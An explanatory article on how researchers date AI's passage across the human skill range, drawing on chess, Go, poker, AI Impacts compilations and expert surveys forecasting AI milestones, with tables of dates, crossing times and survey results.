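# Defining the start and end points of the human skill range for AI milestones

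## What it means for AI to cross the human skill range

AI has overtaken people at many tasks, including board games, card games and labelling photographs. On most of these tasks, machines spent some years better than a novice but worse than a champion. Researchers use the length of this period as evidence about how fast AI improves. Measuring it requires a start date and an end date, and each depends on which human the AI is compared with.

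In poker, the time AI took to cross the human skill range depends on the end point chosen. *AI Performance on Human Tasks*, an independent study of five skills, covers limit Texas hold 'em, the form of poker with fixed bet sizes. It puts 18 years between the first program that played better than average, Loki (1997), and the first superhuman one, Cepheus (2015), both from the University of Alberta. Cepheus far exceeded the skill needed to beat the best living player. It in effect solved the game, so no opponent could expect to profit against it. An earlier Alberta program, Polaris (2007), went on to beat a team of six professionals. If the end point is a win over professionals, the crossing took roughly a decade.

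### Start point, end point and test

The human skill range for a task runs from a chosen low level of human performance, the start point, to a chosen high level, the end point. The crossing time is the number of years between AI passing the start point and reaching the end point. "Superhuman" means above whichever end point is in use, so Polaris was superhuman by the standard of a professional team and Cepheus by the standard of perfect play.

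Dating when AI enters and leaves the human skill range requires a crossing test, which is the evidence needed before a level counts as passed. A single win over a champion is weak evidence because strong players sometimes lose to weaker ones, so winning a match of several games is better evidence. In *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, Grace (2020) looks for the point at which a program would beat the best human more than half the time. For tasks without an opponent, the usual test is whether the AI's average score exceeds a measured human score, called the human baseline.

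### Dates along a ladder of levels

Let t(L) be the first date on which the best existing AI performs at level L or better. The crossing time from start point a to end point b is then t(b) − t(a).

The date t(L), when an AI first reaches level L, never moves earlier as L rises. If level b is higher than level a, any system that has reached b has also reached a, so t(a) cannot be later than t(b).

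Crossing times add along a ladder of levels. If c is higher than b, then [t(b) − t(a)] + [t(c) − t(b)] = t(c) − t(a), because the middle date cancels. It follows that a wider range never has a shorter crossing time. Lower the start point from a to a′ and raise the end point from b to b′, and the new crossing time is

t(b′) − t(a′) = [t(a) − t(a′)] + [t(b) − t(a)] + [t(b′) − t(b)].

The middle bracket is the old crossing time, and each of the other two is zero or positive. If one new program goes from below professional level to above the champion, for example, AI passes both levels on the same date, so the distance between them adds no time.

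An invented game shows the arithmetic. Suppose AI passed four levels on these dates, under two different tests:

| Level | Even odds over many games | One win |
|---|---|---|
| Beginner | 1980 | 1977 |
| Median amateur | 1988 | 1984 |
| Professional | 2003 | 1995 |
| Champion | 2010 | 2001 |

Under the even-odds test, AI took 30 years to go from beginner to champion level. It took 8 years to get from beginner to median amateur, 15 more to reach professional level, and another 7 to reach champion level. The crossing therefore took 22 years if the range starts at the median amateur, and 15 if it also ends at the professional. Under the one-win test, the full crossing from beginner to champion took 24 years.

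Mixing the columns can make a wider range seem quicker to cross than a narrower one. Dating the beginner level by even odds (1980) and the champion level by a single famous win (2001) gives 21 years, but going only from beginner to professional takes 23 years under even odds. The rule about wider ranges holds only if the crossing test stays the same.

The formula also assumes that the levels form a single line from worse to better. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (2026) points out that claims of exponentially growing intelligence rest on the same assumption, because a graph of that growth needs a linear ordering for its vertical axis. The assumption is reasonable for a game with ratings but much less so for something like persuasion, and *superhuman isn't well specified* recommends narrower questions in such cases. The levels must also stay fixed. The title of "world champion"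 changes hands, and if champions improve over the decades, the end point must be the champion of a stated year.

Historical records rarely supply exact dates for the lower levels. Developers tested poker programs almost exclusively against professionals and other programs, and early Go programs had no ratings because they did not enter tournaments. From informed guesses about those Go programs, Grace could conclude only that they had passed human beginners before 1987. The date for the top human level is 2017, so the crossing took more than 30 years. It took at most 49 years, because Grace places the first Go program in 1968.

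### Who stands on each rung

Writers on AI progress draw on a fairly small stock of human levels. Each refers to a different group of people.

| Rung | Population |
|---|---|
| Untrained person | Everyone, including people who have never tried the task |
| Beginner | People who have recently taken it up |
| Median amateur | People who practise it regularly, often only those with a rating |
| Professional | People who earn a living at it or hold a qualification in it |
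| Top ten | The ten highest-ranked people on a given date |
| Champion | One person, either the title-holder or the top-ranked player |
| Best ever | The highest human performance on record |
| Perfect play | Nobody; the rules of the task set this limit |

The word "average" causes the most confusion here. Grace's *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* gives a rating of 1500 for the average player and 800 for a beginner, but that average is over people who play chess. The average person, who hardly plays, would have a far lower rating.

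There are two common ways to set the end point of the human skill range. A best-human criterion uses the strongest person or the highest human score on record. A typical-expert criterion uses the average or median trained practitioner. On a task with thousands of practitioners, these levels can be far apart, and AI may pass the typical expert many years before it passes the best human.

"The worst human" is a poor start point for the range. AI Impacts' *The range of human intelligence* observes that on most tasks human performance extends down to total failure, since a comatose person fails at nearly everything. Almost any working program therefore passes this point, and the measured time to cross the range begins at about the first attempt to automate the task.

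### The AI Impacts series

AI Impacts, a research group that collects evidence about the future of AI, has made the main attempt to gather crossing times in one format. The earliest page in its series, *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in diabetic retinopathy* (Johnson, 2018), covers diagnosing an eye disease from photographs. Johnson used a typical-expert criterion, the average accuracy of ophthalmologists, and reported no beginner level because the first automated systems already performed just below the experts.

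AI Impacts (2020) published five more pages in October 2020. According to their one-line results, AI took around 50 years to cross the human range in chess, over 30 in Go, over 30 in draughts, about 20 in the video game StarCraft and 3 in recognising objects in photographs. The figures for Go and draughts are lower limits, so they don't show in which of the two games the crossing was faster.

These later pages all divide AI's history on a task into three periods: from the first attempt to beginner level, from beginner to superhuman level, and from superhuman level to the best performance at the time of writing. The middle period is the crossing time. The other two let readers compare the years AI spent inside the human range with the years it spent below and above it. In Go, AI spent most of its history inside the range. For photographs, it spent more than 14 years below the range and 3 inside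 it.

That contrast is hard to interpret because "superhuman" refers to different levels of skill in different cases. The StarCraft result stops at a high professional level. For photographs, AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020) uses as its end point the better of two people who had trained themselves on the image categories. Few people practise labelling pictures, and nobody knows how well a gifted and devoted labeller could do. The three years it took to pass a trained annotator therefore can't be directly compared with the fifty it took to pass a world champion.

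AI Impacts also offered the problem to other researchers as a project, with different skill levels. *AI Performance on Human Tasks* reproduces the prompt, which was to find how long machines took to go from the worst performance to average human skill, and from there to superhuman skill. This version adds a middle level that the template lacks and starts from the worst performance instead of the beginner's, so its two periods together should be longer than the template's middle one. The researcher who took up the prompt eventually shifted much of the effort to comparing human and machine strengths, partly because so many programs had faced only experts.

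### How narrow is the human range?

The time AI takes to go from ordinary to exceptional human ability in general affects how much warning people would get. In *Superintelligence FAQ*, Scott Alexander imagines a slow case in which machines match a "village idiot" in 2050, an average person in 2070 and Einstein in 2120. For the last fifty years of that period, some people would still be smarter than the machines, and people could use the time to test the systems and build institutions around them. His 2017 Slate Star Codex post *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* describes the opposite case, in which AI reaches average human level on 1 January 2040 and Einstein's level the next day.

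The case for a fast crossing draws on a picture by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk. Yudkowsky wrote in *My Childhood Role Model* (2008) that in everyday life the scale of intelligence seems to run from the village idiot to Einstein. Yudkowsky's own scale starts with a mouse and a chimpanzee, puts the idiot and Einstein almost on top of each other, and continues far to the right. The two men are so close because their brains have the same parts in the same arrangement and differ at most by "engine tweaks", whereas a chimpanzee's brain has a different design. According to *Taking superintelligence seriously* (Brundage, 2015), the philosopher Nick Bostrom used the comparison in *Superintelligence* (2014) to suggest that the gap between the idiot and Einstein is probably smaller than the gap between Einstein and a superintelligence. Bostrom also forecast a fast or moderate "takeoff" from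 human level to far beyond it, which *Superintelligence 6* (Grace, 2014) summarises as taking minutes to days or months to years. That forecast rests mainly on separate arguments about how much effort would go into AI research and how hard further improvement would be.

Grace (2015), in *Making or breaking a thinking machine*, rejects the inference that AI will cross the human range quickly because human brains are similar. Her analogy is a yard full of rocket cars of one design, some of which barely crawl because a part has broken. Repairing a slow one takes an afternoon, but someone building a first car from nothing, who has just matched the speed of the slowest, may still be two centuries of engineering away from the fast ones. The smartest people may likewise be better copies of a shared design, with fewer harmful mutations. In that case, the similarity of human brains is little guide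 to how much work an AI developer has left. Grace also accepts that variation among people does not show that the crossing will be slow.

The historical record in board games supports Grace. AI Impacts also cites evidence that performance varies widely even among trained people. For example, William Shockley found in 1957 that the top researchers in a laboratory were often at least ten times as productive as the least productive. Yudkowsky's argument had convinced Alexander until he saw the chess and Go data, but he was still puzzled that the range could be so wide. In a 2025 post on X, Yudkowsky agreed that he had underestimated the distance, and added that it was less than 7 per cent of AI's 75-year journey, which would be about five years.

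The board-game figures still fit the dispute imperfectly, because the village idiot and Einstein stand for differences in native ability, while a Go beginner and a Go champion also differ in years of study. AI Impacts says that general intelligence may behave differently because training affects it less. The range between two equally trained players, one dull and one brilliant, would lie inside the range from beginner to champion, so under the same crossing test AI would have crossed it in the same time or less. How much less is unknown, because nobody has dated when AI reached those two players' levels.

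## How surveys of AI researchers name the human to be beaten

Surveys of AI researchers mostly ask about skill levels that AI has yet to reach, unlike historical compilations, which date levels it has already passed. Whoever writes the survey questions therefore has to choose in advance which human AI has to beat. Katja Grace of AI Impacts has led one such survey, the Expert Survey on Progress in AI, four times since 2016. Its tasks compare AI with people ranging from novices to the world's fastest runners, but nearly half of the original tasks specify no human level.

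### Who answered, and what counted as feasible

Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017) describe the first survey round in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* They contacted researchers who had published at either of two leading machine-learning conferences in 2015, and 352, about a fifth, replied. Each respondent was asked about four tasks chosen at random from a list of 32, so each task received only 24 to 52 forecasts.

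A second round in 2022 had 738 respondents. Grace, Stewart and colleagues widened the invitation to six publication venues for the third round, in October 2023. Their paper, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), reports that 2,778 people answered, 15 per cent of those they reached. The round covered 39 tasks, with about 250 forecasts for each. Grace ran a fourth round in 2024, but in October 2025 AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods still listed the results as "coming soon".

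All the published survey rounds count a task as feasible if at least one leading lab, with ample money and staff, could get AI to do it in under a year. Respondents had to ignore whether any lab would want to try. This is a generous test of whether AI has passed a human level, because a level can count as passed even if nobody tries to reach it. Historical compilations rely on demonstrations, so they should give a later date for the same task and the same human.

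In their 2019 survey of machine-learning researchers, Zhang and colleagues asked instead when milestones would be "achieved and made public". A task first becomes feasible, then somebody achieves it, and then the public hears of it. These dates may be close together for a task that labs compete over, but a task that would bring a lab neither money nor fame may become feasible and never be achieved.

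Each forecast in Grace's survey starts as a curve. Half the respondents gave the number of years until a task would have a 10, 50 and 90 per cent chance of being feasible. The other half gave the chance that it would be feasible within set periods, such as 10, 20 and 50 years. The researchers fitted a smooth probability curve Fᵢ(t) to each person's three points and then averaged the curves:

F(t) = [F₁(t) + … + Fₙ(t)] / n

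The published forecast is the time t at which F(t) reaches one half. It can differ from the date the middle respondent would give.

The format of the question also changes the answer. AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) gives the example of composing a song good enough for the US Top 40. The median answer was ten years when the question asked how long it would be until AI had an even chance of doing this, but 27.5 per cent when it asked for the chance within ten years. The survey used both formats for every task, so the effect distorts comparisons between tasks less than it distorts any single date.

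### The people in the task list

AI Impacts' *Concrete AI tasks for forecasting* gives the full wording of the 32 original tasks. Seventeen of them use a kind of person as the standard for AI performance. The table sorts these tasks by that person's skill level and includes the 2016 forecast for each, in years.

| Human in the question | Tasks and 2016 forecasts |
|---|---|
| Novice | Half of all Atari games after 20 minutes' play (6.6); a random new computer game within 10 minutes (12.4) |
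| Typical person | Transcribing accented speech in noise (7.8); recognising an object after one picture (9.4) |
| Fluent speaker unskilled at translation | Translating most kinds of text (8.0) |
| Ordinary worker in the job | Folding laundry like the median clothing-shop employee (5.6); telephone banking (8.2) |
| Expert or professional | Simple factual questions, with web access (7.2); all Atari games, against professional testers (8.8); reading aloud like a voice actor (9.0); open-ended factual questions, with web access (9.8); translating a newly discovered language, against a team (16.6) |
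| Best humans | Angry Birds (3.0); StarCraft II (6.0); a 5-kilometre street race against the fastest runners (11.8); Go with no more practice than a human gets (17.6); the Putnam mathematics contest (33.8) |

The other fifteen tasks set no such level. Five require a feat that an outside body would recognise: high grades for a school history essay, a Top 40 song, a *New York Times* bestseller, theorems fit for top mathematics journals, and poker good enough to win the World Series of Poker. The remaining ten describe a product or an ability, such as assembling any LEGO set or writing readable code for a simple algorithm. One of these mentions a person, since it requires a song that experienced listeners can't tell from a new one by Taylor Swift, but this tests resemblance and doesn't set a level of skill.

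A milestone defined by a feat, such as getting a song into the Top 40, implies a human level but doesn't fix it. The chart always has forty places, so if AI fills it with better music, the next song has to be better still to get in. The mathematics task avoids this problem because it requires theorems publishable in top journals "today". A place on a bestseller list also depends on publicity and the author's name, so a program could write as well as a bestselling novelist and still not make the list.

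None of the seven tasks that Grace and her colleagues added in 2023 includes an explicit human level to beat. The tasks are wiring a new house, building a website that takes payments, fine-tuning a language model, patching a security flaw, replicating a machine-learning study, writing a machine-learning paper of conference quality, and solving a long-standing unsolved problem in mathematics. Only the last implies a level, because no human is known to have solved the problem and any solution would therefore exceed the best human performance on record.

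Short labels for milestones often omit which human the AI is compared with. The caption of the main chart in Grace and colleagues' first paper describes every milestone as matching or surpassing expert or professional performance. Yet the chart includes transcribing speech at the level of a typical person and folding laundry at the level of the median shop employee. A reader who saw only the chart would think several of the end points were higher than the ones respondents were given.

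### Does a stronger human go with a later forecast?

In the 2016 answers, forecasts were only slightly longer for tasks that required beating more skilled humans. The median forecast was 8 years for the seven tasks set below expert level, 9 years for the five set at expert level and 11.8 years for the five set at the level of the best humans. These differences are small compared with the range within the last group, from 3 years for Angry Birds to almost 34 for the Putnam contest. Across all seventeen tasks, the rank correlation between human skill level and forecast length is about 0.18, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means none. Without the Putnam contest, it falls to 0.06.

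Comparing pairs of similar tasks should be fairer, and in several pairs the task with the lower human standard has the shorter forecast, as expected. Respondents gave 9.6 years for writing a school essay that gets high grades and 33 years for writing a bestseller. They gave 8 years for translating as well as an untrained bilingual and 16.6 years for matching a team of experts at translating a new language.

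In each pair, though, the task changes along with the human. A novel is far longer than an essay, and the team's task allows the machine only one bilingual document to learn from. Time limits can even put a novice-level milestone later than an expert-level one. The forecast for matching a novice at an unfamiliar computer game was 12.4 years, twice as long as for beating the best StarCraft players, because the novice-level program gets ten minutes to learn and the StarCraft program has no limit on its training time. Both question-answering tasks use experts as the human comparison, and their forecasts still differ by 2.6 years.

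By 2023 even the weak trend had disappeared. Respondents expected 33 of the 39 tasks to be feasible within ten years, including all 17 that specified a human level. The six they expected to take longer were finding the physical laws of a virtual world, replicating a machine-learning study, wiring a house, writing a machine-learning paper, proving publishable theorems and solving a famous open problem. The work itself made these tasks hard, even without a strong human to beat.

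On any one task, AI can't reach a higher level of human skill before a lower one if the same test is used for both. But the survey has no questions about the same task at two levels, so it contains no forecast of how long AI will take to cross the human range. To get one, Grace's team could ask one random group when AI will fold laundry as well as a new employee and another group when it will match the fastest folder in the trade.

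The closest thing to such an experiment is a change in the definition of human-level AI. An earlier survey asked about machines that could do most professions "at least as well as a typical human". In 2016 Grace and colleagues replaced this with "high-level machine intelligence", which requires unaided machines to do "every task better and more cheaply than human workers". They expected the older wording to produce earlier predicted dates, other things being equal.

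AI Impacts puts the median answers in earlier surveys between 2035 and 2050, against 2057 for the most similar question in 2016. But the new definition also changed from most professions to every task and from equalling people to beating them, and it added a condition about cost, so nobody can tell how much of the delay came from dropping the typical human. Gruetzemacher and colleagues went back to a "typical human" in a 2018 survey, so their dates and Grace's are answers to different questions.

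### Every task by 2047, every occupation by 2116

Some respondents got a different question about general ability. It asked when all occupations would be fully automatable, meaning that for any occupation, machines could do the work "better and more cheaply than human workers". The comparison with people is the same as in the question about tasks. The forecasts are decades apart:

| Survey round | Even chance for every task | Even chance for every occupation | Gap in years |
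|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |

This order, with the later date for occupations, is impossible if an occupation is a bundle of tasks, because machines that can do every task can do every occupation. In 2016, even a single occupation got a later date than all tasks. When asked for the time until an even chance of automation, respondents gave a median answer of 50 years for the job of AI researcher and 40 years for every human task.

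Grace and colleagues do not know what caused the gap, but they offer several possibilities. If respondents took the two questions to describe the same event, the gap is an effect of wording. The instructions also differed, since only the question about tasks told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption. The question about occupations followed questions about truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and a request to think of a job that would be among the last to be automated. Considering real jobs first may have made automation seem harder. Respondents may also have pictured physical work when they read "occupations" but not "tasks". Some may have answered about the adoption of machines, although the question told them to consider only feasibility.

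Neither question specifies which "human workers" the machine must beat. One respondent may picture the average surgeon and another the best surgeon alive, and in a skilled job machines could beat the first many years before the second. Both questions use the phrase, so it can explain the gap only if respondents picture different people for each question. They may well do so, because "surgeon" suggests a trained professional more readily than "task" does.

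A third question in the survey used an even lower standard, asking researchers how far their own area had come towards "roughly human level abilities" since they joined it. The journal version of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) projected each person's rate of progress forward and got a median of 19 years from 2023. The direct question about tasks gave 24 years and the one about occupations gave 93. The projection covers only each respondent's own area and ignores any acceleration, so its closeness to the 24-year figure may be a coincidence.

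A later reanalysis, AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, suggests describing the result as a forecast of when it will be feasible to automate "all tasks or occupations". This replaces two dates with one and hides a difference of about seventy years between the forecasts of two groups of researchers, whom the survey randomly assigned to different questions.

### Poker

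The poker task in the 2016 list is "Play poker well enough to win the World Series of Poker." The champion of a given year is probably not the strongest player in the field, because the main event is a single tournament with thousands of entrants and luck has a large effect on the result. If 5,000 equally good players entered, each would have a 0.02 per cent chance of winning. A player ten times as likely to win as that would still lose 499 years out of 500.

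The words "well enough to win" make the task even less precise. On the weakest reading, any competent entrant plays well enough, because any of them could win with good cards. The strictest reading requires the program to be the favourite against everybody else. Most respondents probably had something between the two in mind. Respondents forecast that the milestone would be reached in 3.6 years, around early 2020.

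There are several possible dates for when AI actually reached this milestone. *AI Performance on Human Tasks* reports that a program called ORAC played world champions at the 1984 World Series of Poker and mostly lost. In 2017 Libratus, from Carnegie Mellon University, beat four professionals by a wide margin at no-limit hold 'em, in which players may bet any amount. In 2019 Pluribus, from Carnegie Mellon and Facebook, beat professionals at six-player tables. Pluribus is the closest match to the survey's task because the main event is also no-limit hold 'em with several players at a table, and the 2019 date fits the forecast well.

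The 18-year crossing from Loki to Cepheus concerns limit hold 'em instead, and it ended a year before researchers answered the survey's poker question. The start point can also be moved down to a first-time player. The compilation rates ORAC above that level, so AI had passed it by 1984 at the latest. AI reached the professional end point in 2008, when Polaris beat a team of professionals, a year after the program first appeared.

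| Start point | End point | Crossing time |
|---|---|---|
| First-time player (by 1984) | Team of professionals (2008) | At least 24 years |
| First-time player (by 1984) | Unbeatable (2015) | At least 31 years |
| Better than average (1997) | Team of professionals (2008) | 11 years |
| Better than average (1997) | Unbeatable (2015) | 18 years |

The first two rows are rougher than the others because nobody officially documented ORAC's level of play, and the program played both limit and no-limit games. Even so, the crossing takes almost three times as long with the widest pair of levels as with the narrowest.

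### How the 2016 forecasts turned out

In *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 "Expert Survey on Progress in AI"* (February 2023), a researcher at Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, checked the survey's 32 forecasts. The researcher estimated that respondents had expected about nine of the tasks to be done by then and that ten were. The researcher was unsure about some verdicts and gave a range of 7 to 15 for the number done.

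The post also computes a Brier score, the average squared distance between forecasts and outcomes:

B = (1/N) Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²

Here pᵢ is the probability that respondents gave to task i, and oᵢ is 1 if the task was done and 0 if not. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who always answers 50 per cent scores 0.25. The researchers scored 0.21. They would have scored 0.26 if they had expected every task to take 1.5 times as long, and 0.29 if they had expected every task to be done 1.5 times sooner.

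The forecasts' score of about 0.21 is respectable but modest. Someone who knew only that ten of the 32 tasks would be done, and gave each a 31 per cent chance, would have scored about the same, though nobody knew that total in 2016. Shuffling the forecasts at random among the tasks worsened the score to 0.31, which is some evidence that respondents could tell easy tasks from hard ones. The method rounded most probabilities down to 10, 50 or 90 per cent, which probably made the forecasts slightly less accurate.

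The verdicts depend on a different test for reaching a milestone from the one in the survey. The survey asked what a lab could do within a year, which nobody can observe directly. The scorer counted a task as done if an AI system had publicly done it. To allow for the extra year, the scorer checked forecasts for 5.5 years after the survey, although 6.5 years had passed. According to the post, this method probably undercounts, since a lab may be able to do something that it has never done or never disclosed.

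The undercount may be larger where the question sets a human level. Only three of those seventeen tasks passed (transcribing speech and the two kinds of factual question), compared with seven of the other fifteen. One likely reason is that showing a program can beat a particular kind of person requires somebody to find such people and hold a contest, whereas anyone can check whether a program sorts a list. Angry Birds may be an example. Respondents gave it an even chance within four years and a 90 per cent chance within six, but the scorer still marked it as not done.

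Judging the milestones also meant deciding what human standard they implied. What counts as "high grades" for a school essay depends on the pupil's class and on the teacher. When a reader objected that ChatGPT was already writing good essays, the scorer cited a teacher who had given two of its history essays 9 out of 20 or lower. The scorer then had ChatGPT write an essay on whaling and the industrial revolution and sent it to another history teacher, who gave it 5 out of 9, a strong pass for a British pupil of 14 to 16. The scorer kept the verdict at "not done" but thought that the newer GPT-4 would probably succeed. According to the post, the scorer also changed their mind about StarCraft and about explaining a program's moves in games, which raised the Brier score from 0.19 to 0.21.

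The post's summary table again changes which humans the AI is compared with. The race against the fastest runners becomes "Beat a human in a 5km race", where almost any jogger would count as the opponent. Playing a new game about as well as a novice becomes "Win any random computer game". The scorer worked from the full descriptions, so the labels may not have affected the verdicts, but anyone who reuses the table without those descriptions will be scoring different milestones.

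### The mathematics milestones

The longest task forecasts in the survey are in mathematics. In 2016 respondents expected AI to need about 34 years to match the best entrants in the Putnam contest, whose problems are hard but have known solutions, and 43 years to routinely prove theorems fit for top journals. By 2023 the forecasts had dropped to under ten years for the Putnam and 22 years for theorems. A new task, solving a long-standing open problem such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, got the longest of the 39 task forecasts, at 27 years, or 2050.

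AI had to solve only one problem from a list to meet the milestone, so respondents were predicting that even the first solution would probably not come until the middle of the century.

Experts in a later survey disagreed widely about such problems. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) cites a 2025 panel run by the Forecasting Research Institute, in which a quarter of the experts gave an 81 per cent chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem by 2040, and another quarter gave 30 per cent.

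A single publishable proof is not enough for the task about journal theorems, because AI must prove such theorems "routinely". The task also includes "generating the theorems to prove", and proving a conjecture that a mathematician has already stated is no evidence that AI can choose a theorem worth proving.

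## Chess, from beginner to the highest-rated player

Chess has a finer scale of human skill than any task in the surveys, because tournament players have Elo ratings. Chess federations calculate these numbers from players' results, and the gap between two players' ratings predicts what share of the points each will score against the other. A player rated 200 points above an opponent should score about 76 per cent.

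Regan's *Rating Computer Science Via Chess* gives the usual rating landmarks. Players call anyone above 2200 a master, and the titles of international master and grandmaster require 2400 and 2500. Only 11 people had reached 2800 when Regan wrote it. By the Elo formula, a champion at 2820 should score about 97 per cent against a master at 2200, and that master should score about 98 per cent against an average player at 1500.

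### Where the 49 years come from

Grace measures from 1957, when a program supposedly played at a rating of about 800, to 2006, when a program's rating passed every human's.

The start point comes from a graph in *Robot*, by the roboticist Hans Moravec (1998). It shows computer chess ratings rising from 800 in 1956, labelled "infant", to over 2700 in 1997, labelled "world champion". Moravec gave no source for the ratings. Grace read the first point as 1957 and took it to be a program by Alex Bernstein and his colleagues at IBM. She also found a 2002 magazine chart, again without sources, that put a machine above 1000 in about 1950. Starting there would lengthen the crossing to 56 years. Grace preferred Moravec's graph because it seemed more reliable and because she would rather understate the width of the human range than overstate it.

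The little other evidence about Bernstein's program is consistent with a beginner's rating. Bernstein said it could play a complete game, including castling, promotion and capturing en passant. According to History of Information, it could beat an inexperienced opponent. In *The History of Computer Chess Part 4*, Bernstein said it played "a sort of respectable beginner's game". Nobody rated the program at the time, so the 800 rating is an estimate.

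The end point comes from the rating list of the Swedish Chess Computer Association, which tests chess programs on home computers. In 2006 the program Rybka 1.2 was rated 2902 on this list, above the highest human rating up to then, Garry Kasparov's 2851. Magnus Carlsen raised the human record to 2882 in 2014, but that is still below Rybka's rating, so the end date is 2006 with either record.

### A dated ladder

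Tournament reports and the accounts of people who built the machines supply dates for several levels in between.

| Level | Date | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Beginner (about 800) | 1957 | Bernstein's program plays complete games |
| First tournament against people | January 1967 | MacHack VI scores half a point in five games |
| Average player (about 1500) | 1967 | MacHack VI has a provisional rating of 1493 |
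| Master (2200) | 1983 | Belle receives an official master's certificate |
| Grandmaster, one tournament game | November 1988 | Deep Thought beats Bent Larsen |
| Champion, one game | February 1996 | Deep Blue beats Kasparov |
| Champion, match | May 1997 | Deep Blue beats Kasparov 3.5–2.5 |
| Higher rating than any human | 2006 | Rybka 1.2 reaches 2902 |

Richard Greenblatt, a programmer at MIT, entered MacHack VI in the Massachusetts Amateur Championship in January 1967. Chess for All Ages' *That 'History-Making Tournament'* (2017) reprints the tournament director's report. The program lost four of its five games and drew the other against a player rated 1365. It received a provisional rating of 1239, and the director called it "a beginner".

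Grace's beginner is about 440 points weaker than the director's. The director was presumably comparing the program with people who enter tournaments, while Grace's figure describes people who have recently learned the game. The director's beginner at least has a documented rating, and using it as the starting point shortens every crossing time that starts in 1957 by ten years.

MacHack's rating rose to 1338 on a June 1967 list and 1493 on a list later that year, which is close enough to 1500 to say that programs reached the average player's level in 1967. MacHack's exact level is uncertain. Computer scientist Jonathan Schaeffer reports on ChessBase that Greenblatt remembered an official rating of 1523. *HITECH Becomes First Computer Senior Master* (Berliner, 1988) gives about 1440, and *Communications of the ACM* gives about 1600. A more cautious date would be the early 1970s, when Northwestern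 University's CHESS programs performed at about 1600.

On these records, AI went from what the director considered beginner level to the level of the average player within a year. Greenblatt was improving the program during that time, but ratings based on a few games are unreliable, and the director described its play as "extremely erratic".

The first machine to become a chess master was Belle, a special-purpose computer that Ken Thompson and Joe Condon built at Bell Labs. Sources disagree about the year. The Chessprogramming wiki links the achievement to 1981, while the Computer History Museum's photograph caption *Valvo, Mittman, Newborn and Thompson at the 13th North American Computer Chess* (1982) links it to 1982. In *Question about Program called Belle*, a member of the rival Cray Blitz team recalls that Belle got its certificate at the 1983 world computer championship. To qualify,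 a machine needed a rating of at least 2200 from 24 or more games, and Cray Blitz, rated 2250, was about five games short.

*Chess and Informatics*, a set of lecture slides, lists Cray Blitz as the first program with a master rating, in 1981. The sources may disagree because some count provisional ratings and others count only established ones. The ladder uses 1983, the date with the clearest test.

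A one-win test would move the date for reaching master level back to 1978, when CHESS 4.7 won a game against David Levy, an international master with a rating of 2380. *Chess and Informatics* records this as the first computer win over a master. Levy still won the match 4.5–1.5. He had bet in 1968 that no computer would beat him in a match within ten years.

### The Fredkin Prize

Some of these levels became official targets before any machine had reached them. Peterson (1997) reports in *Silicon Champions of the Game* that the computer scientist Edward Fredkin set up a three-stage prize for computer chess in 1980. Thompson and Condon won $5,000 for the first machine to reach master level. The Carnegie Mellon University students who built Deep Thought won $10,000 for the second stage, and IBM's Deep Blue team won $100,000 for beating the world champion.

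Descriptions of the middle stage differ. The Chessprogramming wiki calls it international master status, while Time calls it a grandmaster rating. Feng-hsiung Hsu, one of Deep Thought's designers, wrote in AIList Digest (1988), a mailing list for AI researchers, that the actual condition was a performance above 2500 over 25 consecutive games. He added that American ratings usually ran 70 to 100 points higher than international ones. An American 2500 is therefore about 2400 to 2430 on the international scale, just enough for an international master. The two descriptions probably refer to the same number on different scales.

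Deep Thought easily passed the threshold, with a performance rating of about 2660 on the American scale, or roughly 2560 to 2590 on the international one. A performance rating is the rating at which a given set of results would be the expected outcome. The machine's ordinary American rating, which changes more slowly, was 2551 according to the Chessprogramming wiki. Converted to the international scale, that is slightly below grandmaster level.

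The year 1988 also produced several candidates for the first win over a grandmaster:

- In August, Deep Thought beat Igor Ivanov. Berliner (1989), in *Deep Thought Wins Fredkin Intermediate Prize*, notes that Ivanov was only an international master but that people generally thought him as strong as the average grandmaster.
- In September, Hitech, another Carnegie Mellon machine, beat the grandmaster Arnold Denker 3.5–0.5 in a match. Berliner, in *Hitech Defeats Denker in AGS Challenge Match*, gives Denker's rating as 2410 and says that he no longer played as actively as at his peak.
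- In November, Deep Thought beat Larsen, whose international rating was 2560, in a regular tournament.

The ladder uses Larsen's defeat because he had both the grandmaster title and the strength to match, whereas Ivanov lacked the title and Denker lacked the strength. It was only one game, though, and by mid-December Deep Thought had lost its other two games against grandmasters.

Each stage of the prize used a different test. Belle qualified through a rating, Deep Thought through its results over 25 games, and Deep Blue through a match against one person. The gaps of five and then nine years between stages therefore reflect both the distance between human skill levels and the change in the evidence required.

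### Deep Blue

Hsu and part of the Deep Thought team moved to IBM in 1989 and 1990 and built Deep Blue there. *Deep Blue* (Campbell, Hoane and Hsu, 2001) describes two versions, the first of which, from 1996, had 216 special-purpose chess chips and searched 50 to 100 million positions a second. It won the first game of a six-game match against Kasparov, the reigning champion. *Kasparov versus Deep Blue* (Schaeffer and Plaat) identifies this as the first time a world champion had lost to a computer under tournament conditions. Kasparov then studied the machine's weaknesses and won the match 4–2, with three wins and two draws in the remaining games.

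For the rematch in May 1997, IBM more than doubled the number of chips and redesigned the part of the system that judges positions. The team also worked with the grandmaster Joel Benjamin to correct weaknesses from earlier games. Kasparov won the first game and Deep Blue won the second. After three draws, Kasparov made a known opening mistake in the sixth game and resigned after 19 moves, which gave Deep Blue the match.

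### The crossing times

Each cell below gives the number of years from the start point on the left to the end point at the top. "Grandmaster" means one tournament win over a grandmaster.

| Start point | Master (1983) | Grandmaster (1988) | Champion, one game (1996) | Champion, match (1997) | Top rating (2006) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beginner (1957) | 26 | 31 | 39 | 40 | 49 |
| Average player (1967) | 16 | 21 | 29 | 30 | 39 |
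| Master (1983) | – | 5 | 13 | 14 | 23 |
| Grandmaster (1988) | – | – | 8 | 9 | 18 |

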